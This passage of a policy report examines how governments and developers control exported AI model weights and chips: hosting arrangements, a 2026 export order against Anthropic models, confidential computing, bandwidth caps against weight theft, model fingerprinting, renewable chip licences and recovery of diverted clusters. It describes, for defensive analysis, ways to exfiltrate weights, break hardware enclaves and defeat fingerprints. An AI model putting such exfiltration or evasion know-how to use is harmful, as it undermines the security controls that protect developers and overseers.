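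The developer could put the weights on its own servers in Singapore, rent servers from a local cloud company, or give the bank a copy to run in its own building. Each successive option brings the model closer to the bank's records but gives other people more opportunity to copy it.

| Arrangement | Who could copy the weights | Who could alter the model | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network access; weights stay in the US | Developer's staff, or a hacker who breaks in | Developer | Developer, at once |
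| Developer's own servers abroad | Also anyone who gets into the building, including the host government | Developer | Developer, unless someone seizes the servers |
| Rented servers abroad | Also the cloud company's staff, if the encryption fails | Developer, and anyone who obtains a usable copy | Developer or cloud company |
| Copy handed to the customer | Customer's staff | Customer | Customer; the developer can only enforce its contract |
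| Published weights | Anyone | Anyone, in their own copy | Nobody |

Customers can also use a model to train their own without obtaining its weights. In this process, called distillation, they send the model a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. The developer can see these questions and block the accounts, but a customer with its own copy of the weights can distill the model unobserved.

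### When the government treated network access as an export

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), so American users lost access too. A provider usually knows which country an account is in, but not the citizenship of everyone who uses it.

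The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). During the 18 days they were in force, Anthropic's customers saw how completely a developer controls a model when it keeps the weights. If the bank in Singapore had held its own copy of the weights, Anthropic could have asked it to stop using the model but could not have forced it to.

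Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the order's legal basis was weak. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the giver "releases" the technology. Someone who uses a model over the internet sees its answers but not its weights. BIS had said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The export rules also do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code. That would weaken any reply from the department that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities.

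The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to the weights themselves is probably a release. The government therefore has a stronger legal case for controlling weights when a developer hands them over than when the developer keeps them in the United States. In practice, the government has more influence when the developer keeps them, because it can give orders to an American company that still controls the model.

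### Locking weights to approved hardware

A developer that uses servers it does not own can try to make the weights unreadable to the servers' owner. Engineers call this confidential computing. It usually works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends only the encrypted file abroad. The key stays on the developer's own key server.
2. When the foreign server starts, its chips record which software they have loaded and sign that record, using attestation.
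3. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine chips and that the software is a version the developer has approved.
4. If both checks pass, the key server sends the key in a form that only those chips can read.
5. The chips decrypt the weights inside a protected area of memory, which the server's owner cannot normally read. The key server logs the release.

An employee of the cloud company who copied the file from the disk would get only the encrypted version. If the employee changed the software to export the weights, the signed record would no longer match the approved version, and the key server would not send the key. But attestation only confirms that the server is running the approved version, so it cannot reveal a flaw that the developer missed when approving it.

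The developer also has to protect the key from its own staff. It can split the key into three shares, give one to each of three people, and require two of them to cooperate to release the key. If each person has a 5 percent chance of taking a bribe, independently of the others, the chance that at least two will is about 0.7 percent. Splitting the key protects it only until its release, because the foreign server needs the whole key to run the model.

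Access logs should record every key release, every login and how much data leaves the building. The developer should send these records straight to a separate site, so that an intruder who takes over the foreign server cannot edit them.

### How long does it take to steal a terabyte?

Model weights are easy to copy, but the file is large. A developer can take advantage of this by limiting how fast any data can leave the building. The minimum time to send the file is:

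**time = file size in bits ÷ speed of the connection**

One terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits, or about a trillion weights at one byte each.

| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 0.5 megabits per second | 185 days |

A thief could copy the weights in one evening at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about three months at 1 megabit per second, giving the security team that long to notice. If the thief used only a tenth of the permitted 1 megabit per second to avoid attention, the theft would take about two and a half years, and the model might be badly out of date by then.

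The abandoned 2025 rule used the same idea. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have required data centres under its main approval programme to work out the data rate each connection needed and block anything faster. Any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less would have had to be a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that only answered users' questions. A limit of 1 megabit per second would not have avoided this requirement, because the 93 days needed to extract the weights at that speed is less than six months. The weights would also have had to be on devices that no other organisation used.

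The main difficulty is that the answers users receive must also leave the building. A chatbot that writes 50 words or word fragments a second, at about four bytes each, sends each user roughly 1,600 bits per second. A limit of 1 megabit per second would therefore support about 600 users at once, which might be enough for the bank in Singapore. A service with 100,000 simultaneous users would need about 160 megabits per second, and at that speed someone could copy the weights out in 14 hours. A popular service therefore also has to check that its outgoing data contains only answers.

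A thief could cut the transfer from 93 days to about 46 by compressing the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality. The limit also has to cover the whole building, since ten connections limited to 1 megabit per second each could together send the uncompressed file in just over nine days. A network limit does not stop someone from carrying out a portable drive, so guards still have to control who enters and what they take out.

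### How well do these safeguards hold?

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five levels of security, which range from being able to stop amateurs to being able to withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state hackers.

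Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced stronger protection for the company's model weights. It described more than 100 security controls, including limits on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. This is the company's own account of its security, and the controls are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. A developer could face a stronger opponent abroad, where the host government can send police into the building.

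Confidential computing no longer slows AI models much. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) ran language models on Nvidia chips with the protection on and off. The slowdown was under 7 percent for most typical requests and close to zero for the largest models, so a developer has little reason to leave the protection off.

Confidential computing is less secure when the attacker has physical access to the machine. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to spy on the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from the protected areas of both Intel and AMD servers, including the keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. Because the protection on Nvidia's AI chips relies on the main processor, the Intel attestation keys also let them run AI work without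 that protection while the server appeared to be secure.

That result is serious for weights held abroad because the attack requires physical access to the server, which the owner of a foreign data centre always has and an outside hacker lacks. Confidential computing therefore protects well against hackers and dishonest junior staff, but poorly against a cloud company that decides to steal the model or is ordered to by a government. A developer that fears the data centre's owner should put its own guards and cameras around the servers, or keep the weights in its home country.

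### What can an audit of weights show?

An auditor at a foreign site can confirm that the weights are unaltered by calculating the file's hash and comparing it with the hash of the developer's original. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone changes even one bit of the file. The auditor can also compare the key server's log with the list of approved servers. If the developer approved 40 servers and the log shows key releases to 41, someone has to explain why at least one unapproved server received a key.

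The logs would look normal even if someone had used a secret connection or recorded the weights as they moved through the server's memory. A clean log is better evidence when the auditor can compare it with a record the operator does not control, such as a telecoms company's measure of how much data left the building. If the logs account for 2 terabytes in a month and the telecoms company carried 3, the extra terabyte is large enough to hold a copy of the model.

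An auditor who finds a suspicious model on sale can try to trace its origin by fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its behaviour or by patterns in its weights.

The tool described in *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2025) could tell 42 versions of language models apart with more than 95 percent accuracy by asking each one only eight questions. This is impressive for a test with so few questions, but it would be weak evidence in court, because at 95 percent accuracy an investigator who tested 1,000 online services would get about 50 wrong answers.

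A developer can also train secret questions and answers into a model before releasing it. If a suspicious model gives the secret answers, it is probably a copy. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) put 24,576 such pairs into a model with 8 billion weights without making it noticeably worse, and the pairs survived ordinary further training. A developer needs many pairs because each test reveals one to whoever runs the model, who can then block it. A developer could also put different pairs in each customer's copy to find out which customer leaked the model.

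These tests work less well against a thief who expects them. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery, Contente and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting methods and got past all of them while keeping the model useful. They assumed that the attacker runs the model and can change its answers, which would be true of a company selling access to a stolen model.

Comparing the weights directly is more reliable. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared all 210 pairs among 21 published models and correctly identified every pair with a shared origin. An investigator using this method on a stolen model needs the suspect's weights, and would probably have to get them through a court order or a raid.

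All of these methods work only on a model that someone has already found. If a foreign intelligence agency runs a stolen copy on its own isolated network, investigators will never be able to query it, and even clean logs cannot rule out such a copy.

### When the customer fears the developer

Customers can have the opposite worry, that the developer keeps too much control. The most prominent example is a domestic one, the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

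On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled against a similar designation under another law, calling it unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

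The case is imperfect evidence of how much customers generally fear a developer's influence, because the two sides were also in a political quarrel. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated that the Pentagon had "kicked [Anthropic] out of our building", according to the legal publication Lawfare. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, so some observers saw the order as punishment.

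Still, the technical worry is reasonable. A developer that runs a model for a customer can change how it answers or stop the service. Even a customer that runs its own copy may depend on the developer for updates and would struggle to find a hidden change in them. A foreign government also has reason to worry because the US government can give the developer orders. In June, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days without having done anything wrong.

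A foreign ministry could reduce this risk by insisting on a fixed version of the model and testing each update before installing it. It could also ask for a share of the encryption key. If the developer, the ministry and an independent company each held one share, and any two shares were enough to run the model, the developer could no longer stop the service alone. To stop the ministry from using the model for something the licence forbade, the developer would have to persuade the independent company to withhold its share too.

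## Can exported chips be limited or switched off from a distance?

A developer that runs its own model can cut off foreign customers immediately, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but a chip maker cannot similarly switch off chips in someone else's building. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that nobody can disable the company's chips remotely. The United States could still put pressure on a chip's owner by having companies withhold spare parts, repairs and software updates. Designers could also build limits into chips before sale, or require each chip to renew a licence to keep working.

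### Withholding parts, repairs and updates

Once AI chips are running, their owner needs little from the maker. At the American supercomputing centre's fault rate of 0.45 percent a year, an owner with 1,000 chips and no replacements would still have about 982 working after four years. Fans, power supplies and network equipment also fail, but many companies sell replacements.

Software updates matter more, because new AI models often run poorly on old software. But an owner whom Nvidia had cut off could try to get a copy of an update from another customer. Nvidia could make that harder by releasing updates only to chips on a register. The old software would still work, though, and an owner who suspected that an update contained a lock could refuse to install it.

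Companies have withdrawn service from installed equipment before, with limited results. In October 2022, after new American export rules, the toolmakers KLA and Lam Research paused support for machines already installed at YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. YMTC kept producing and turned increasingly to Chinese toolmakers. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and technical help to Russian airlines in March 2022. The airlines kept most of their Western jets flying, partly by taking parts from grounded aircraft and buying others through intermediaries.

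AI chips need much less regular maintenance than aircraft or chipmaking tools, so losing service would probably hurt a chip owner less. The threat of withdrawing service works best on a large cloud company that wants engineers on call and a place in the queue for next year's chips. It doesn't work on people who buy smuggled chips, because they have no service contract.

### Limits built in before sale

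A designer could restrict what a buyer can do with the chips. In a "fixed set", chips exchange data at full speed within their group but only slowly with chips outside it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a proposal to limit outside traffic to 1 gigabyte per second. The buyer could run models on each group but would struggle to combine hundreds of groups to train a large model.

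Suppose the groups are training a model with 100 billion weights and have to exchange two bytes per weight, or 200 gigabytes, after each round of calculation. The exchange would take 200 seconds at the limited speed and half a second on a connection 400 times as fast. If each round of calculation takes ten seconds, the limit would leave the chips waiting about 95 percent of the time.

Engineers are learning to train models with much less communication. Ansari reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of which speed limit would block the largest training runs without hampering legitimate scientific computing, so Ansari rates limits of this kind inside the chip as speculative. A fixed set also would not stop a diverted group of chips from running a finished model. Its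 main advantage is that it needs no remote authority, so no government or hacker could use it to shut the chips down later.

### How does a renewable licence work?

Nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that its owner has disconnected and shielded. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to run. Renewal would work like this:

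1. The chip generates a new random number, and its owner passes the number to the authority that issues licences.
2. The authority carries out whatever check the licence depends on, such as a location check or a review of the owner's reports.
3. If the chip passes, the authority signs a licence that is valid only for that random number.
4. The chip checks the signature and adds to an internal allowance. The owner cannot use the same licence twice, because the next request will contain a different number.
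5. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops or slows down until it receives another licence.

A licence can allow a chip to run for a set time or do a set amount of computing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the chip does not need an internet connection, since a technician could bring in the licence on a portable drive.

Designs differ on what happens when a licence lapses. In Petrie's design, the chip would stop working. Ansari describes a scheme from RAND that would cut the chip to 1 percent of its normal performance, so a cluster of 1,000 chips would do the work of ten. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests always allowing a basic set of safe tasks, which would soften the effect on an honest user whose renewal went wrong.

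### What would a 90-day licence prevent?

Suppose 1,000 chips renew their 90-day licences and someone diverts them the same day. Before they stop, the chips can provide at most:

**1,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 2.16 million chip-hours**

That is about three-quarters of the chip-hours DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model, so the loss could still be serious. But smugglers would lose time moving and installing the servers. If that took 30 days, they would have 1.44 million chip-hours left.

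The calculation assumes that the licence expires after a set time and survives a loss of power. In Petrie's 2025 design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a chip that smugglers unplugged and shipped to China would not work when it arrived. The design would be less effective against a tenant who sublet the chips to a Chinese developer, because nobody would need to unplug them.

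An allowance measured in operations can also last longer than its designers expect. If the authority allowed enough operations for 90 days at full speed, a chip running at 40 percent of that speed could continue for 225 days.

Shorter licences reduce the possible loss but require more renewals, each of which can fail through an error. The table assumes an honest data centre with 10,000 chips, where one renewal in 10,000 fails this way.

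| Licence term | Maximum chip-hours from 1,000 diverted chips | Renewals per chip each year | Honest chips stopped each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2,160,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 30 days | 720,000 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 days | 168,000 | 52 | 52 |
| 1 day | 24,000 | 365 | 365 |

A few isolated errors would be tolerable, since the data centre already loses about 45 chips a year to faults. A failure at the licensing authority would be much worse. With one-day licences, all 10,000 chips would stop if it could not issue new ones for three days. Petrie recommends licences that last long enough for communication to be restored, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. A 30-day licence that operators could renew a week early seems a reasonable compromise.

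The licence stops a diverted chip only if the authority notices the diversion. If each check catches half of the diverted chips, a diverted chip will run for an average of two terms instead of one, and the expected loss under 90-day licences will double to 4.32 million chip-hours. If the owner can hide the diversion at every check, the chip will keep running indefinitely.

### What exists so far?

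Some commercial chips already have features that the manufacturer can unlock after sale. Ansari compares RAND's licensing scheme to Intel On Demand, which Intel has used to control access to processor features. But a government that wants to train AI models is much harder to defend against than a customer who hasn't paid for an extra feature.

Nvidia's H100 has a secret key, checks that its firmware is genuine and counts its own operations, all of which a licensing system could use. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, estimated that a firmware update could add basic licensing to existing chips within a year. The chips would need to verify new firmware, refuse to reinstall older versions and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power.

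| Mechanism | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud provider cuts off a customer | In everyday use |
| Chip maker unlocks features after sale | Used commercially |
| Software reports a chip's identity and location | In use on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Firmware makes existing chips renew a licence | Design |
| Circuits throughout a new chip enforce a licence | Design |
| Chip enforces a fixed set | Proposal |
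| Several governments jointly control licences | Proposal |

Nvidia mentioned no way of disabling chips when it made Fleet Intelligence, the tool in the third row, compulsory for some foreign customers.

Ansari describes off-switches and remote disabling as technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop mechanisms inside the chip, and another four years to get them into widespread use. If companies started in January 2027, chips that need a licence to run would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Older chips would keep running without a licence unless their owners installed a firmware version of the mechanism.

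In 2025, U.S. Representative Bill Foster planned a bill directing regulators to write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters. The Chip Security Act is less ambitious because it does not require companies to be able to disable chips.

### Could an owner break the lock?

Existing chip security is a poor basis for a remote lock that must withstand attacks by the chip's owner. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out protections against the most capable attackers, found that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still rely on a server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. It also notes that chip makers' commercial security plans exclude physical attacks. Someone who buys a smuggled chip has physical access to it and can spend months attacking it. The TEE.fail attack on Intel and AMD servers showed how much such access can help.

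According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it is unclear whether current chips could protect their secret keys from physical extraction. Ansari considers the H100's existing counters the weakest basis for measuring a hostile owner's computing, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

Petrie's 2025 design puts thousands of small licence-checking circuits throughout the chip. Each controls a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or directing data. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100. They store only a public key, so reading one would not help an attacker forge a licence.

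An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the parts of the chip those circuits control. If an attack on one circuit worked 99.9 percent of the time, the chance of defeating all 10,000 would be about one in 22,000. That figure assumes each attack succeeds or fails independently, but a flaw in a shared design could let an attacker defeat every circuit at once, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

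Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, billion-dollar private project from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Stopping a government that attacks openly is a more ambitious goal. Petrie's arguments are about a design, and they are much weaker evidence than an attack on a finished chip would be. A company could start by making a small batch of the chips and paying outside experts to try to break them.

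Attackers could also steal the authority's signing key, which would let them issue unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent people to approve each use of the key, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If one key covered 50,000 out of a million chips, a thief who stole it could unlock only that 5 percent.

### Who would control the off-switch?

Nvidia's main objection to kill switches is that unauthorized people could use them. In its statement, the company calls them "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and points out that its GPUs run medical scanners and air-traffic radar. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

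How serious the danger is depends on the design. Export licences could apply only to data-centre chips and exclude scanners. A thief with the signing key could start chips but could not stop those that already had a valid licence. To stop chips, an attacker would have to destroy every copy of the key, block renewals or take over the licensing authority. Backup keys and longer licences reduce the first two risks but do little about the third, because a government that legitimately controls the authority could also abuse it.

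Nvidia particularly objects to controls that work without the user's knowledge or consent. A renewable licence could be public, with its terms in the sales contract and its code open to inspection. That would answer the complaint about secrecy, but not Nvidia's broader objection to a permanent control that the user cannot remove.

Some proposals would divide control among governments. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* discusses chips that would accept a licence from any one of several governments. If the United States, Japan and Singapore could each renew a chip's licence, Washington alone could not shut down a data centre in Singapore. But diverted chips would keep running if any of the three governments helped the smugglers. Requiring all three to agree would prevent that, but it would also let any one of them shut down honest users' chips. Ansari rates joint control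 as speculative and considers sovereignty a bigger obstacle to remote disabling than engineering.

Renewal also requires data to leave the building, which may worry the owner of a secure site. In Petrie's design, each chip sends out about 10 kilobytes per renewal, or 100 megabytes for 10,000 chips. Even if someone secretly replaced all that data with a model's weights, sending out one terabyte would take 10,000 renewals, or about 27 years at one a day. Shorter secrets, such as passwords, could leak much faster, so the owner would still want to inspect the traffic.

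### Would buyers turn to Chinese chips?

Chinese officials were suspicious of Nvidia's chips even without a licensing system. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20 in 2025 and demanded documents about a backdoor it said the chip contained. The episode suggests that chips with an actual off-switch would be very hard to sell in China, though it does not show that the H20 had a backdoor.

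Buyers elsewhere could have similar fears. An operator might accept a small risk of accidental shutdown but worry that the US government would refuse to renew its licences during a trade dispute. A refusal would be most likely when relations were bad and replacement chips were hard to get. A slower Chinese chip that the US government could not disable might then seem safer to buy.

Nvidia has become more willing to accept controls. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report describing the company's November 2026 compliance programme as a shift from its earlier opposition. In written testimony days later, Huang conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia did not endorse remote disabling in either the programme or the testimony, and it can support tracking while opposing an off-switch.

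Burga answers the concern about lost sales by arguing that broad export bans also drive customers away. Under Burga's plan, a company in a country with a high risk of diversion could buy the equivalent of 200 H100 chips a year without a licence, or 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Chip makers would not have to add the features, and if someone later broke them, the limits would be no looser than before. The plan relied on an exemption in the AI Diffusion Rule, so it would need rewriting now that BIS does not enforce that rule.

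Other supporters also make modest claims. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that deactivate in unauthorised places, and expects them to reduce smuggling but not to replace export controls. Avellar and Grunewald limit their near-term proposals to detecting violations and leave enforcement to investigators. This avoids the risk of a mass shutdown, but a smuggled chip can keep working during the investigation.

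Whether buyers accept renewable licences will depend largely on what they get in return. A Malaysian company that now needs official permission for most advanced chips might agree to 30-day renewals if that let it buy more chips, and sooner. G42 can already buy chips without an export licence until April 2027, so it has little reason to accept an off-switch before then.

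## How can control be regained once equipment and weights are mixed?

Commingling means mixing licensed chips, computing work or weights with others so that nobody can account for them separately. For example, investigators may find diverted chips in the same racks as licensed ones, doing the same work for the same customers. How much control a government can regain depends mainly on whether anyone can still tell the items apart.

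### Three kinds of mixing

When an operator runs licensed and diverted chips in one cluster, each chip still has its own serial number and secret key, so an inspector can sort them if a record shows where each was supposed to go. Sorting gets harder over time because technicians move chips between servers during repairs.

When authorised and unauthorised customers use the same chips, the operator can close the unauthorised accounts but cannot take back the computing those customers have already used. If a tenant sublet its capacity and shared its password, the logs may show only one customer.

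Weights become mixed when someone copies an exported model, trains it further, or uses its answers to train another model. A copy has the same weights as the original, while further training can change every weight slightly. A model trained only on the original's answers may contain none of its weights, even though it has learned some of the same abilities.

Suppose an operator in Malaysia holds 8,000 chips under licence and has added 2,000 of the same type that a middleman diverted from another buyer. All 10,000 are in 1,250 servers on one network.

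### What can the law reach after installation?

*§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses* lets BIS revoke a licence without notice. BIS can also order a shipment in transit to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. The section gives no similar power over chips that have already arrived.

An Entity List entry also mainly restricts future supply. According to BIS, it adds licence requirements for exports, re-exports and transfers involving the listed company. Megaspeed's entry covers every item under the EAR, with a presumption of denial, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). It does not order the company to switch anything off. Stanciuc notes that listed firms struggle to get spare parts and updates for equipment they already run, though AI chips need few parts.

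A denial order with the standard terms in BIS's *Part 764* goes further by barring anyone from installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying or testing exported American items that the denied company owns or controls. It also bars anyone from acquiring such items from the company, so Nvidia would need BIS's permission to buy back its chips. If BIS wants the chips returned, it should write an exception into the order.

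General Prohibition Ten most directly covers continued use. Nobody, including a foreign company, may use, store, sell, move, finance or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. If the Malaysian operator knows that 2,000 of its chips were diverted, it breaks this rule by running them or even storing them. On a plain reading, the other 8,000 do not become unlawful just because they share a network with the diverted ones.

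A repair company may know that the cluster contains diverted chips without knowing which they are. Any chip it works on has a one-in-five chance of being diverted. It is unclear whether that counts as knowledge, but a careful company would probably refuse to work on the cluster at all. This gives the operator a strong reason to identify the diverted chips.

BIS has used the prohibition this way for aircraft. In March 2022 it published a list of about 100 planes that had flown to Russia in apparent violation of its rules, and warned that refuelling or repairing them anywhere could be illegal. BIS could also publish the serial numbers of diverted chips, which would make it hard for a repair company to claim it didn't know the chips had been diverted.

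**Seizure.** *Adding Injury to Insult* quotes a statute that lets American customs officers seize goods if they have probable cause to believe that someone is exporting them illegally or has already done so. The officers can do this at an American port, but in a Malaysian data centre they would need the host government's help. Argentina helped in this way in 2022 by holding a Boeing 747 that an Iranian airline under a denial order had passed to a Venezuelan one. The plane reached Florida about 20 months later, in February 2024, and AI chips could do much of their useful work during a delay that long.

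**Negotiated return.** Anyone who discloses an illegal export can send the item back to the United States after notifying BIS, but needs permission to use, store or sell it. Return is legally the easiest option, but at $30,000 a chip the Malaysian operator would be giving up hardware worth $60 million. It would want something in exchange, such as a smaller penalty or a licence for replacements. Disclosure can reduce the penalty only if the operator comes forward before the government learns of the violation from another source and starts an inquiry.

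### The reprieve of 31 May 2026

BIS faced a large-scale version of this problem in 2026. When it stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some companies concluded that Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries could buy advanced chips without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to those subsidiaries.

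The same guidance let many of the chips stay where they were. "Until further notice", it does not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities are otherwise consistent with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing affected items. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the guidance covers both the chips and servers containing them.

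Nobody has published a count of the affected chips. One unnamed industry source, cited by Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters, estimated that companies had exported hundreds of thousands in the year before the guidance. If the number was 300,000 and the chips ran all year, they would provide about 2.6 billion chip-hours, more than 900 times what DeepSeek reported using to train V3. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it, because a letter from the Commerce Department already required it to get a licence.

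Baker McKenzie (*BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*) and Hogan Lovells (*BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*) both read the guidance as relief from General Prohibition Ten. But BIS did not license the chips or forgive the original sales. Greenberg Traurig calls the reprieve limited and temporary, and suggests that BIS's reference to voluntary disclosure may signal closer enforcement. Baker McKenzie advises operators to recheck their obligations whenever they add customers or capacity. The Malaysian operator could hardly claim good faith if it knew that a middleman had diverted its 2,000 chips.

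The best argument for the reprieve is that BIS caused much of the confusion. Officials themselves feared that Chinese companies had bought the servers legally, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. Without the reprieve, operators and repair companies that had relied on the 2025 announcement could have broken General Prohibition Ten by continuing their work after reading the guidance. Asia Times adds that the reprieve avoids potential liability and compensation claims against chip suppliers. A sudden shutdown would also have hurt innocent tenants and given operators a reason to hide their chips.

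But Chinese-owned companies keep the computing power that the controls were meant to deny them. The terms are also vague. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators" or say when it would issue further guidance.

BIS also asked for nothing in return, although it had a precedent for asking. After the United States lifted its embargo on Libya in 2004, BIS let companies deal with less sensitive American equipment that had reached Libya illegally. Within 90 days of first dealing with it, they had to report everything they knew about how it got there. More sensitive equipment needed a licence. BIS viewed applications favourably for civilian uses and generally refused them for military, police or intelligence uses. The policy excluded anyone involved in the original illegal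 export.

BIS could have made the 2026 reprieve conditional in the same way, by giving operators 90 days to register their chips' serial numbers, owners and main customers. Some would have lied or ignored the request, but BIS would have gained a partial register with little effort, and operators that registered would have had a clearer right to keep operating. The November 2026 rule applies some of the pressure that the reprieve lacked. A Chinese-owned data centre that provides its parent with more computing than the threshold allows probably has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

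### A recovery in six steps

There is no standard procedure for sorting out a mixed AI cluster, but existing rules and security practice suggest an order.

1. **Stop new supply.** Sellers withhold chips, parts and updates, and BIS revokes any unused licences. The operator also cuts off any customer it knows to be unauthorised, since that customer could otherwise copy data or delete logs during the investigation. In April 2026 Bridge Data Centres, owned by Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site, according to Asia Times. A tenant that owns its servers may take them elsewhere, so someone should record where they go.

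2. **Preserve records.** The operator copies its delivery notes, repair records, access logs and bills to a place it does not control. This has to happen early because many systems overwrite old logs. BIS requires a company to keep its records after losing a licence. For voluntary disclosures, BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years and normally allows 180 days for a full account.

3. **Recount and identify every chip.** The auditor uses attestation to match each running chip to the maker's list. Software could check thousands of running chips in a day. Inspectors would have to examine the silent ones by hand, and at ten minutes each, 500 would take about 83 hours.

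4. **Separate the doubtful chips.** The operator takes them off the network, switches them off and seals them in storage, where nobody needs to break the seals for repairs. The operator must first ask BIS for permission, because General Prohibition Ten also covers removing and storing items.

5. **Replace keys and accounts.** The operator closes every account and reopens it only after checking who owns the customer. It also replaces passwords, network certificates and any keys that decrypt weights. Waiting until after the separation ensures that the new keys go only to approved machines. An operator usually cannot replace the secret key built into a chip, so it should retire any chip whose key a thief may have extracted.

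6. **Return, retire or relicense.** The owner sends the doubtful chips back, destroys them in front of a witness or applies to keep them. Permission to keep a chip does not cancel liability for the original violation.

Suppose the recount in Malaysia matches 7,900 chips to the operator's licence and 1,950 to another buyer, leaving 150 that match neither. Some of the 150 may be legitimate replacements whose paperwork nobody updated. At the fault rate of 0.45 percent a year, 8,000 licensed chips would need about 72 replacements in two years. The operator should put both the 1,950 and the 150 in storage, and keep the 150 there until it can explain them.

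Relicensing is the step most open to abuse. If BIS approved diverted chips too readily, buyers could smuggle first and apply for a license later. BIS could reduce the incentive to do this by counting the diverted chips against the operator's next order. An operator that wanted 3,000 new chips and kept 2,000 diverted ones would then get only 1,000 new ones. BIS should not relicense diverted chips to an operator that knowingly took part in the diversion, even on these terms.

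| Step | Precedent | Only proposed for AI clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Stop new supply | Nvidia's no-sell list; Entity List entries | Updates only for registered chips |
| Preserve records | BIS's record-keeping rules | Live copies of logs held by an outsider |
| Identify every chip | Nuclear stocktakes; the count Megaspeed commissioned | Matching every chip's signature to the maker's list |
| Separate doubtful chips | Sealed storage of nuclear material | Sealed storage of chips from a working cluster |
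| Replace keys and accounts | Routine after computer break-ins | Ownership checks before reopening each account |
| Return, retire or relicense | BIS's return procedure; the Libya rule | Counting diverted chips against future orders |

### Dividing up a mixed cluster

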